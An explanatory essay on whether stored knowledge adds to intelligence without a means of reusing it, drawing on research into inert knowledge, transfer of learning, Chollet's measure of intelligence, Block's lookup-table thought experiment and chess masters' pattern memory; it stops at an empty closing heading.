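# Whether accumulated knowledge is worth anything to intelligence without a way to reuse it, and what human expertise suggests

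## What the question asks

The claim in dispute is that accumulated knowledge adds nothing to intelligence without some way of finding it, applying it and adapting it. People who learn a foreign language at school, for example, often cannot recall words in conversation that they know in an exam. A pupil in a French shop may be unable to think of the word for "receipt", yet give it when asked to translate it. Psychologists call such knowledge inert, and they disagree about what causes it and what it is worth. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have met a version of the same problem, since a machine can hold a great deal of knowledge and still do badly on a task its makers did not prepare it for.

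### Having knowledge and using it

The exam and the shop show that the verb "know" covers two things. One is the store, which is everything a person or system has retained, whether or not they can use it on a problem. The other is reuse, which means finding something in the store that is relevant to a present problem, applying it, and adapting it where it does not fit. A vocabulary exam mostly measures the store, because the pupil can see from the question what to look for, while in a shop the pupil has to work that out without the shopkeeper's help.

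Inert knowledge is knowledge that a person can state when asked but does not use when it would help. *Anchored Instruction and Its Relationship to Situated Cognition* (Cognition and Technology Group at Vanderbilt, 1990) defines it in similar terms and gives two examples. In the first, from the educational researcher Carl Bereiter, a teacher gave her students a long, difficult article and ten minutes to learn as much as they could. Nearly all of them started at the first sentence and read until the time ran out. Afterwards they admitted that they knew better, since earlier classes had taught them to skim for main ideas and look at the section headings. In the second, the group asked entering college students what logarithms were for. Most had no idea. They remembered logarithms as exercises for getting the answers to logarithm problems, and the group doubted that such students would think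 to ask for log tables in a contest to multiply large numbers without a calculator.

These cases are less alike than they look. The readers had the knowledge they needed but did not think of it. The students had never learned what logarithms were for, so arguably they lacked the useful part of the knowledge. *Inert Knowledge* (Renkl, Mandl and Gruber, 1996) sorts the explanations in the literature along these lines. Some researchers blame access, arguing that people have the knowledge but do not monitor and direct their own thinking well enough to call on it. Others blame the structure of the knowledge, arguing that people hold it in a form they cannot apply. A third group doubts that knowledge is something a person stores, because they think it is tied to the situation in which the person acquired it. If they are right, knowing a word in an exam and knowing it in a shop are not quite the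 same knowledge.

Knowledge can be inert even when the person understands it. *Inflexible Knowledge*, a 2002 column by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, describes a student who understood classical conditioning (learning to associate two events) from the usual example of dogs, food and bells, but didn't recognise it in an example about bed-wetting. Willingham argues that she understood the meaning, but that her understanding was tied to the details of the first example.

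The term "inert ideas" comes from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used it in a January 1916 address to Britain's Mathematical Association. *The Organisation of Thought, Educational and Scientific* (Whitehead, 1917) printed the address, though most later writers cite it from his 1929 collection, *The Aims of Education*. He meant ideas that the mind merely receives, "without being utilised, or tested, or thrown into fresh combinations". He thought an education made of them was harmful as well as useless, and he defined education as "the acquisition of the art of the utilisation of knowledge". To him, utilising an idea meant relating it to the stream of perceptions, feelings, hopes and thoughts that makes up a life, which includes much more than solving problems.

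Whitehead wanted schools to teach a few main ideas thoroughly and put them to use at once. He was not asking them to teach thinking instead of facts, and he wanted educated people to have expert knowledge of something in particular. The traditional reason for teaching a child to solve quadratic equations was that the mind is an instrument, which one sharpens first and uses later. Whitehead accepted this as a half-truth but called it one of the most dangerous conceptions in the theory of education, because a mind is active from the start and nobody can postpone its life until it is sharp. He described the problem memorably in his address, but he offered no experiments and no measure of how large it is.

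### The steps of reuse

A physician examining a patient remembers another from two weeks earlier who had the same important symptoms, and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment to decide on the new patient's. The example comes from *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), a survey of the branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and working from its solution. The physician's use of the earlier case feels like a single act but has at least five parts.

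The physician must first notice that something already known bears on this patient. The physician then recalls what the earlier patient's illness turned out to be and which treatment that patient received. Next, the physician matches the two cases symptom by symptom, ignoring resemblances that do not matter, such as hair colour. The old solution may then need adapting. If the earlier patient was a man and this one is a child, the dose may need to change. Last, the physician checks the result against the other facts about this patient and against what happens once treatment begins.

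Researchers divide the sequence differently. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, has three stages: retrieval, mapping (lining up two cases by the relations among their parts and carrying inferences from the old one to the new) and evaluation. In evaluation, the reasoner checks whether the match is consistent, whether the inferences contradict anything known about the new case, and sometimes whether they serve the reasoner's goal. Gray and Holyoak, in *Teaching by Analogy*, add that after working through an analogy, a person may form a schema, an abstract pattern drawn from several cases that identifies a type of problem and how to solve it. Aamodt and Plaza also end with learning, since their programs keep each solved case and the reason for each failure. Reuse therefore adds to stored knowledge, which makes it hard to study either one entirely alone.

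This report separates noticing from retrieving, though Gentner does not, because a person can have the right material fresh in memory and still not connect it with the problem in hand. This happened to many of the students whom Gick and Holyoak gave a helpful story before their radiation problem. Psychologists speak of spontaneous access when someone thinks of relevant knowledge without being told that it is relevant. The distinction also lets experimenters test why people fail. They can hint that some earlier material might help, which leaves people only to retrieve it, match it to the problem and adapt it. If people then succeed, they had failed to notice that the material was relevant. If they still fail, the trouble lies in one of the later steps, or they never stored the knowledge they needed.

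Some of the simpler programs that Aamodt and Plaza describe skip steps too. They find the stored item most like the new one and give the new one the same label, without adapting the old solution. Aamodt and Plaza regard the ability to modify a retrieved solution as characteristic of typical case-based systems, and that ability matters when a problem only partly resembles the stored cases.

### Near, far and negative transfer

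Most of the evidence on reuse comes from studies of transfer, the effect of earlier learning on a different, later task. The effect can be positive, zero or negative. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, concede that no sharp line divides transfer from ordinary learning, because even a simple memory test takes place at a different time from the learning, and perhaps in a different room. The term becomes interesting when performance differs between settings, as when a student uses correct grammar in an English test but not in everyday speech, or solves the problems at the end of each chapter but not similar ones mixed together at the end of the course.

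Near transfer is transfer to tasks much like the ones learned, as when a garage mechanic repairs the engine of a new model whose design is much the same as the old. Far transfer is transfer to tasks in a different field or setting. In *Transfer*, Misko (1995) repeats the example of someone who brings habits of precision from mathematics to working out the possible moves in a game of bridge. Perkins and Salomon call "near" and "far" intuitive notions that resist precise definition. They point to puzzles that share one logical structure under quite different stories, and say it is unclear whether moving from one such puzzle to another is near or far transfer. A claim that far transfer is rare therefore depends somewhat on where its author drew the line.

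Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes later performance worse, as when learners of a second language carry over the word order of their first. *Learning and Transfer*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's *How People Learn*, describes an experiment by Luchins and Luchins in which participants had to measure out a required amount of water using three jars of different sizes, *a*, *b* and *c*, and an unlimited supply. One group first solved five problems with the same recipe, *b* − *a* − 2*c*. They filled the second jar, poured off enough to fill the first once and the third twice, and kept what was left. Later problems also had a shorter solution. For example, if the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20, the recipe works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3. People trained on the recipe very often kept using it,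 while people without the training used far more direct methods.

The trained group noticed, retrieved and applied what they knew, but never checked whether something simpler would do. Reusing their knowledge hindered them, which is a different problem from inert knowledge, where people fail to recall what would help. This kind of interference, called negative transfer, is probably the smaller problem for education, since Perkins and Salomon think it mostly affects the early stages of learning a new field and that experience corrects it.

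The measure of success matters as much as distance, because memory tests can make two kinds of teaching look equal when transfer tests would show a difference. *Learning and Transfer* describes work by the psychologist Max Wertheimer in which some pupils memorised a procedure for finding the area of a parallelogram, while others learned to see that moving a triangle from one side to the other turns the figure into a rectangle. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms, but the pupils who had memorised the procedure responded to unfamiliar figures by saying they hadn't covered that yet.

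A transfer test can also be too strict. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, object to the classic definition of transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. The anthropologist Jean Lave found that educated adults did not use school methods to compare prices while shopping, which is a failure by the classic definition. Yet *Learning and Transfer* cites Lave for a group of Californian homemakers who had a working method that was different from the one taught in school. They did very well at best-buy calculations in the supermarket but badly on equivalent paper-and-pencil problems.

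### Two meanings of intelligence

Whether a store of knowledge "adds to intelligence" depends on what intelligence is, and the parties to this dispute do not all define it the same way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces two conceptions through psychology and AI. In the first, intelligence is the collection of skills someone has now at particular tasks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, was using this conception in 1968 when he described the field as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. In the second, intelligence is how well someone copes with what is new. Chollet quotes a paraphrase of John McCarthy, another founder, in which the aim of AI is to build machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, which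 is acquired knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about the unfamiliar.

In people, skill and intelligence usually occur together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and Chollet grants that we can safely call that person intelligent. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its makers can give it almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

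If intelligence is present skill, the language pupil's stored French counts for something, since passing a vocabulary exam is a task and the pupil can do it. If intelligence is coping with new situations, the French counts only as far as it helps the pupil in the shop or makes the next language easier to learn. Some disagreements about knowledge and intelligence come only from this difference in definition, but people who accept the second meaning can still disagree about how much coping with new situations depends on already knowing a lot. In *Cumulative Learning*, for instance, Thórisson and colleagues (2019) want a generally intelligent machine to use existing knowledge efficiently while it learns new things, which gives stored knowledge a role even in learning.

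### Three readings of the claim

The claim that knowledge is worthless without reuse can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The strict reading is that unused knowledge is worth nothing. This would be false if knowledge that a person never consciously applies helped in some other way, for example by making the next lesson easier to follow. Whitehead went further, calling inert ideas harmful.

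On the conditional reading, knowledge is worth nothing until someone adds a means of reuse, and may then be worth a great deal. An archive in a script that nobody can read is useless today, but a larger archive would be worth more once somebody deciphered the script. Value on this reading is roughly the amount of knowledge multiplied by the means of reuse, so it is zero if either is zero, and each is worth more as the other grows. Sheikhlar and colleagues (2020), writing about machines that learn many tasks, make half of this point, that the ability to transfer knowledge becomes more valuable as experience accumulates. The evidence to look for is knowledge that went unused until a hint or a better index brought it into use.

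The most ambitious reading is the general-method reading, on which knowledge is worth little without a teachable method of reuse that works across fields. The conditional reading can be true even if this one is false, because each field might have its own means of reuse, which learners might pick up along with the facts and be unable to apply elsewhere.

Three views differ over these readings. People who hold that knowledge without reuse adds nothing to intelligence accept the conditional reading, usually thinking of intelligence as the ability to cope with new situations. Those who hold that expertise is mostly a large store of knowledge, such as familiar chess positions, can accept the conditional reading as a truism. But they reject the general-method reading, because they think long practice in a field supplies both the knowledge and the means of using it. Those who hold that the organisation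 of knowledge is itself the method of reuse also accept the conditional reading, and deny only that the means of reuse is something separate that could be added later. They think it consists in how a person has arranged the knowledge, including a grasp of when, where and why it applies.

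## The view that knowledge without reuse adds nothing to intelligence

Researchers who want to build machines that learn many different tasks over a long working life state this view most bluntly. Their practical worry is that a program that starts every task from nothing gets no benefit from the hundred tasks it did before, even if it has kept accurate records of them. Philosophers and decision theorists have reached similar conclusions for their own reasons.

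### Learning that accumulates

In *Cumulative Learning*, Swarup, Mahmud and colleagues describe the ability to "apply the knowledge learned in one context to a new context" as a critical feature of intelligence. They imagine an artificial agent that must learn several types of task over its lifetime. The agent should become increasingly well adapted to its environment, because it can draw on earlier tasks when learning each new one. They use "cumulative learning" to mean both accumulating knowledge and applying it, so an agent that only accumulated knowledge would not be doing it. This view makes reuse necessary for intelligence but leaves open whether unused knowledge might be good for something else.

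Thórisson and colleagues use the same term and examine memory more closely. They list storage (keeping the relevant parts of experience) separately from what they call remembrance, "bringing relevant knowledge to bear on a task or problem", and a learner could be good at one and poor at the other. Their ideal learner merges each new piece of information with what it already knows, correcting and generalising as it goes, so that the result applies to as many situations as possible. It has to work this way because the boundaries between tasks are unclear. They ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, and then ask the same about doubles, a child opponent and squash. Much of the difficulty lies in recognising which existing knowledge applies to a new task.

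In a footnote they define learning as acquiring knowledge that applies to goals the learner might face, now or in the future, and remark that their view does not address "non-actionable knowledge". That leaves such knowledge out of their account without showing that it is worthless. The words "might face" also cover a lot. A learner cannot know in advance everything that will matter to it (if it could, they point out, it would hardly need to learn), so it has good reason to keep much that it has no present use for. NARS, one of two systems the group has built, reorganises its knowledge without doing so for any particular problem, so that it can use the knowledge on whatever problems arise. These researchers therefore value knowledge because it might be used, and their view does not require the strict reading.

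Vogelstein, Braverman and colleagues take a more extreme view in *Lifelong Learning*, a set of slides on machines that learn throughout their lives: "If one cannot transfer, one cannot learn in any meaningful sense." They draw this lesson from a theorem that Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) set out in full in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*.

Classical learning theory assumes that a learner's test data come from the same source as its training data. Geisa and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how much a learner gains from data from any source. They use a measure called learning efficiency. For transfer, this is the learner's error on a task after training on that task's data alone, divided by its error after training on all available data. Suppose the error is 20% with the task's own data. If adding the other data lowers it to 10%, the ratio is 2 and transfer is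 positive. If the error stays at 20%, the ratio is 1 and the extra data have not helped with this task. If it rises to 25%, the ratio is 0.8 and the extra data have made performance on the task worse.

This improves on comparing two learners' scores, because one learner may beat another without any transfer, either by starting with better assumptions or by making better use of the task's own data.

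Under the theorem, a learner that can improve at a task by using data from outside it can achieve positive transfer, but the converse does not hold. A learner incapable of transfer therefore cannot learn from outside data, which is not very surprising. It does not follow that such a learner cannot learn. The pupil who knows French words only in exams has still learned them, in the ordinary sense of "learned". The rest of the claim in the slides depends on the word "meaningful", which reflects a decision about which learning to count.

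### Chollet's definition

François Chollet makes that decision openly by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines that efficiency over a range of tasks, relative to what the system started with, what it has experienced, and how much the tasks require it to generalise.

Chollet first distinguishes a system from the programs it produces. During training, the system is given situations from a task, receives feedback, and writes what he calls a skill program, a procedure for doing that task. The skill program then works alone during evaluation. The program has the skill, but any intelligence belongs to whatever wrote it. A chess program that never learns anything new may therefore be very skilled and show only the intelligence of its programmers.

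Chollet then measures everything in lengths of programs. He borrows this from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, and call it the solution. Three quantities go into the definition:

- Priors (P) are the part of the solution that the system already contained before training. They measure how much shorter a description of the solution becomes for someone who has the untrained system to hand.
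- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that the system received in training, added up step by step. Repeating a lesson the system has already mastered adds nothing, and neither does information that has no bearing on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the part of the solution that the training data do not supply. If the shortest program that fits the training data also does the whole task, GD is zero, and the system never has to go beyond what it has seen.

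For a single task, the contribution to intelligence is roughly

skill × GD / (P + E)

and Chollet averages this over the ways the training might go and over all the tasks in the range, giving more weight to tasks that matter more.

In an invented example, two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task whose GD is 0.5. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second started with priors of 0.3 and needed experience of 0.6, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the first is three times as intelligent as the second, even though they perform equally well on the task.

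His argument that makers can buy skill follows from the same ratio. Adding training data raises E. It also lowers GD, because the training then covers more of the situations that the evaluation will draw on. The score falls towards zero while the skill holds steady or improves. In the extreme case, the makers record a good answer to every possible situation, and the system performs perfectly without having to generalise.

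Artificial general intelligence is popularly defined as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, an organisation that promotes Chollet's approach, calls this a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. An employer has little reason to care how a machine acquired its skill, as long as the work stays the same. On Chollet's view, a store of knowledge can therefore be very valuable to its owner while contributing nothing to intelligence.

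In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The formula for this efficiency is useful as an account of what a good test should control for, but nobody can use it to score a system directly, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a task.

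Chollet's measure also treats useful knowledge oddly. Someone who knows Latin will probably learn Italian faster than someone who doesn't, but the measure counts the helpful part of the Latin among the priors and discounts the advantage, so the Latinist need not come out as more intelligent. Relevant knowledge appears only in the denominator. For Chollet, knowledge adds to skill, and intelligence is the rate at which a system turns what it has into more skill, so strictly speaking even reusable knowledge does not add to intelligence. Swarup and colleagues give stored knowledge more credit, since their agent is supposed to become better adapted as its reusable knowledge grows. Earlier learning could still raise intelligence in Chollet's sense if it improved how a system learns as well as what it knows at the start. Thórisson and colleagues list learning to learn separately from knowledge transfer.

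### A machine with an answer to everything

Philosophers discussed a machine that stores every answer long before Chollet. They usually imagined it taking the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses to all possible inputs would pass, though nobody would ordinarily say it was thinking. The philosopher Ned Block worked out the details of such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

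In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. The machine would get through an hour's test without a mistake, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

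Some readers feel that this changes the meaning of "intelligent", which normally depends on what a person can do. Block replies with the example of a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His chess is brilliant, but we stop admiring him once we learn how he does it.

The machine has a perfect store and a kind of retrieval, but it does nothing else that a physician does with a remembered patient. It needs only exact matches, so it never has to recognize similar remarks or adapt a reply. The example therefore counts against the idea that intelligence is a large store plus a way of looking things up. Block called the missing element a "richness" of information processing. He did not claim to know exactly what it was, but guessed that it might involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. By "intelligence"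 he meant something like having thought or reason at all, not what makes one person cleverer than another.

Block himself raised the obvious objection that the machine is impossible. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine has to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He added that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head.

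The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that a table of all conversations is logically possible but argues that it is physically impossible. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), he starts from an estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information, and rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe. The table doubles in size with every extra bit of conversation it must cover, so a store of 10^200 bits runs out after roughly 670 bits of conversation. At about five bits per English word, that is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

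Shieber's later calculations, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), set a stricter limit. If storage filled the universe, with one bit in each smallest volume that physicists consider meaningful, it could hold enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. But a usable machine must be much smaller, because signals have to cross it in time for it to reply and cannot travel faster than light. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would be limited to 5.6 seconds.

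A judge can hold only a few conversations, and a table might happen to contain just those. Shieber deals with this by sampling. If testers choose 1,000 conversations at random from all possible conversations, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all conversations is around one in 10^27. A table covering half of all conversations would be almost as impossibly large as the complete one, so a machine that passes must be doing something other than looking up answers.

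Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, is extremely interested in the reply that, to explain how a compact and efficient program could converse like a person, we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. He is reluctant to conclude that compactness makes a program conscious, but the argument about reuse doesn't need that conclusion. When situations vary enough, no store of knowledge can be large enough without some way to apply a little knowledge to many cases. Descartes had an early version of this idea in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he denied that a machine could have enough separate organs to cope with every contingency of life.

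The argument fails where situations vary little. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a table of the right moves is enough to play it perfectly. Programmers have compiled tables for every chess ending with seven pieces or fewer, and no human can compete with them. The case for reuse applies to open-ended situations, and how much of a physician's or an engineer's work is open-ended is an empirical question. Block himself suggested that a real machine might imitate conversation using a small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks.

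### Knowing how, and knowing too much

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the same complaint about people. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The pupil memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he cannot tell which maxim a position calls for. Ryle distinguished owning knowledge as a museum owns its exhibits from owning it as a workshop owns its tools, and thought only the second was effective possession.

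Ryle thought that giving the pupil further maxims about when to use the first ones would not help. The pupil could apply the new maxims stupidly too, and would need yet more maxims to apply them well, without end. At some point the pupil must simply be able to do it. If Ryle is right, no amount of added information can turn stored knowledge into competence, so the means of reuse must be something other than more facts.

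Philosophers still argue about this. In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson maintain that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it is a way for oneself to do it. But they add that the person must grasp this fact in a practical way, which reciting a maxim does not guarantee. On their account, the chess pupil still lacks something. They dispute whether it is a kind of knowledge, but a teacher need not take a side. Ryle's regress also allows that the pupil may need no special faculty and would become competent by playing a few thousand games.

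If knowledge is only as good as its use, some of it may not be worth having. Gilbert Harman came to this conclusion in *Change in View* (1986), where he advised people not to clutter their minds with trivialities. He was arguing against the idea that a rational person should believe everything that follows from what they already believe. Anyone who knows that grass is green could infer that grass is green or the moon is made of cheese, that grass is green or the moon is made of chalk, and so on forever. These conclusions are all true, but someone with limited memory and time would be foolish to collect them.

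Aaronson points out that people don't know all the consequences of what they know. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. People know some facts only if somebody asks them, and there is no sharp line between the facts they know at once and those they could work out with effort. This makes it hard to separate stored knowledge neatly from its use. A person who derives a new consequence from old facts has learned something without receiving new information, and the value of a set of facts depends heavily on what the person can do with them.

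Thórisson and colleagues argue that a system that cannot forget will eventually run out of memory, and that well before then it may have too much knowledge to process in the time available. NARS therefore forgets by lowering the priority of some items, which saves time, and deleting others, which saves space. Even when storage is cheap, an unused fact can slow a system down because the search for something useful may have to go past it.

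Unused knowledge could add nothing to intelligence and still be valuable. Some philosophers hold that truth is worth having for its own sake, and Michael Lynch defends a version of this view in *True to Life* (2004). On this view, understanding why the sky is blue has value even if it never helps solve a problem. Someone can agree and still admit that the understanding makes them no better at solving problems. The view, if correct, therefore refutes only the stronger claim that unused knowledge is worth nothing at all. Harman's advice may leave room for it, since he thought that whether to take on a belief depends partly on whether one has an interest in the question.

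### What a fact is worth to a decision

The most exact version of this view comes from decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), worked out what a rational person should pay for information before making a choice. The amount is the expected result of choosing after getting the information, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

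Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and that carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of discomfort and getting wet causes 10. Without a forecast, a walker should carry the umbrella, because leaving it at home has an expected discomfort of 3. With a perfect forecast, the walker carries it only on wet days, and the expected discomfort falls from 1 to 0.3, so the forecast is worth 0.7. The same forecast is worth nothing to a walker who uses the umbrella as a walking stick and would bring it in any weather, because it cannot change what that walker does.

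I. J. Good proved the general result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If evidence takes no time or money to obtain, and a person revises their probabilities correctly and always chooses the option with the highest expected value, then looking at the evidence before choosing never lowers the expected result. It raises the expected result if some possible finding would lead to a better choice, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For Good's ideal reasoner, information that cannot change any choice has a decision value of zero, so it does no harm. Anyone who agrees with Whitehead that idle knowledge is harmful must therefore point to some way in which people fall short of the ideal, such as having to spend time searching or applying what they know in the wrong place.

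A small model puts these pieces together. For one stored item and one problem that its owner meets,

net value = q·r·g − c − m·L

Here q is the chance that the item is relevant to the problem, r is the chance that its owner then finds and applies it, and g is the gain from doing so. The loss from searching is c, the chance of misapplying the item is m, and the loss when that happens is L. These values are invented, only to show the pattern: q = 0.05, g = 70, c = 0.2, m = 0.02 and L = 10. The average loss from searching and misapplication is then 0.4 per problem, and the average gain is 3.5 times r.

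| Chance of finding and applying the item (r) | Net value per problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.11 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 |

An item that is never reused has a slightly negative value. Its value becomes positive once its owner finds and applies it on about one relevant occasion in nine. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.8 nearly quadruples that value, so if values add up, a person would need four such items at the lower rate to match one at the higher. The model also covers Harman's trivialities, since an item relevant to fewer than one problem in 140 has a negative value even with r at 0.8.

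The chance r depends on noticing, retrieving, matching and adapting. If each step succeeds 75% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 32% of the time. A person could therefore be fairly competent at every step and still fail to use most of their relevant knowledge.

The model rests on assumptions that evidence could overturn. It assumes that an item is beneficial only when applied to a problem. If half-forgotten history makes the next history book easier to follow, even for a reader who never consciously applies it, the value at r = 0 could be positive. The model may also overstate the costs. Knowledge that never comes to mind cannot be misapplied, and it may not slow down a search either. In that case it is worth zero, as in Good's theorem, and the −0.4 describes only knowledge that gets in the way without ever helping. The model also treats q as known, but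 few learners can say which of their facts will matter in ten years.

The most doubtful assumption is that r does not depend on how much a person knows. Knowing more might lower r by making the useful item harder to find among useless ones. It might equally raise r, if a chess player who has studied thousands of positions finds the relevant one more easily because of the others. In that case nobody could supply the means of reuse separately from the knowledge, and Ryle's pupil would do best to learn more chess.

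## The view that expertise is mostly a large store of knowledge

Ryle's chess pupil memorised every maxim his teacher could think of and still played badly. Psychologists who study strong players would reply that he had learned too little, and the wrong kind of thing. On their account, a master knows tens of thousands of particular arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge explains most of what an onlooker would attribute to clever reasoning. The master needs no separate skill for finding the right item, because recognising a familiar arrangement is much like recognising a word.

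### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But the masters thought about good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. He also found a large difference in memory. After seeing a position from a game for five seconds, masters could put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse.

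In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly on the first try, the club player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces from real positions over the board at random. On these boards playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore did not have a better memory in general.

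Their explanation was that the master remembers the pieces in chunks, which are familiar groups that a person recognises and remembers as single units. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* illustrates this with the digits of pi. Anyone who knows them can remember them as one item, while ten unrelated digits take up ten places. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be using chunks of about four. Chase and Simon thought that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and that the label leads to the full pattern in long-term memory.

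They looked for the chunks by timing how the players placed the pieces. Pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart tended to defend one another, stand close together and share a colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause had few of these relations. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

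Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger. In middle-game positions the master's first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, but the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger groups, or might use general knowledge of chess to work out where some pieces should be. In a later study, *Expert Chess Memory*, masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study, and the theory gained "templates", large structures in long-term memory that help a player store and retrieve a whole position.

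### How many patterns a master knows

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation to estimate that a master must know between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later writers usually quote the figure as 50,000, which is about the number of words a college-educated person knows. Simon and Chase also proposed that reaching a high level takes some 10,000 hours of practice and study, so a master would learn about five patterns an hour.

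If masters know that many patterns, a few should turn up by accident even on a random board. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 sets of results and found that the strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had only one master. The advantage is small. For every 400 points of Elo rating, the scale that ranks chess players by their results, players remember about one more piece on random boards and about five more on real positions.

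The same result appears outside chess. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined studies of games, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. This is good evidence that experts hold many small patterns. A random chess board has no plan or opening to grasp, so theories that attribute expertise entirely to a deeper understanding of the whole position cannot easily explain the advantage.

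### Recognition is already a kind of reuse

Chess masters also have a method for using their store of knowledge. In a second paper, *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) describe expert memory as an "indexed data base", in which recognising a pattern brings up what it means and what to do about it. Recognising a weakened king's position therefore lets a master notice that something they know is relevant and retrieve it in one step, whereas people with inert knowledge fail at the noticing or the retrieving.

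A player who recognises a promising move still has to check whether it works in the current position. The psychologist Dennis Holding criticised chunk theory for neglecting this kind of search. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replied that search needs recognition to suggest moves worth examining. This agrees with de Groot's finding that masters chose better moves to consider but did not search less, which suggests that their knowledge had not replaced search.

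Chess players' retrieval of patterns also depends on which squares the pieces occupy. Gobet and Simon had a computer program learn patterns from several thousand grandmaster positions, then tested its recall of 50 new positions and their mirror images. It recalled 65% of the pieces in the normal positions and 63% when the board was flipped top to bottom, but only 53% when it was flipped left to right. The flipped positions contain the same attacks and defences, but the patterns are on unfamiliar squares. Human players had trouble with reflected boards too. These results count against the strongest version of Holding's suggestion that masters might need far fewer than 50,000 patterns if they could recognise the same pattern in either colour and anywhere on the board.

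The program's recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns it had learned, so going from 10,000 patterns to 20,000 improved it about as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

Chess therefore supports the conditional reading and counts against the general-method reading. Masters can use what they know quickly, but they acquired this ability along with the patterns, and it works poorly even on a mirror-image board. Its speed can also lead to mistakes, as when strong players fixate on a familiar solution and miss a better one.

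### Can knowledge make up for aptitude?

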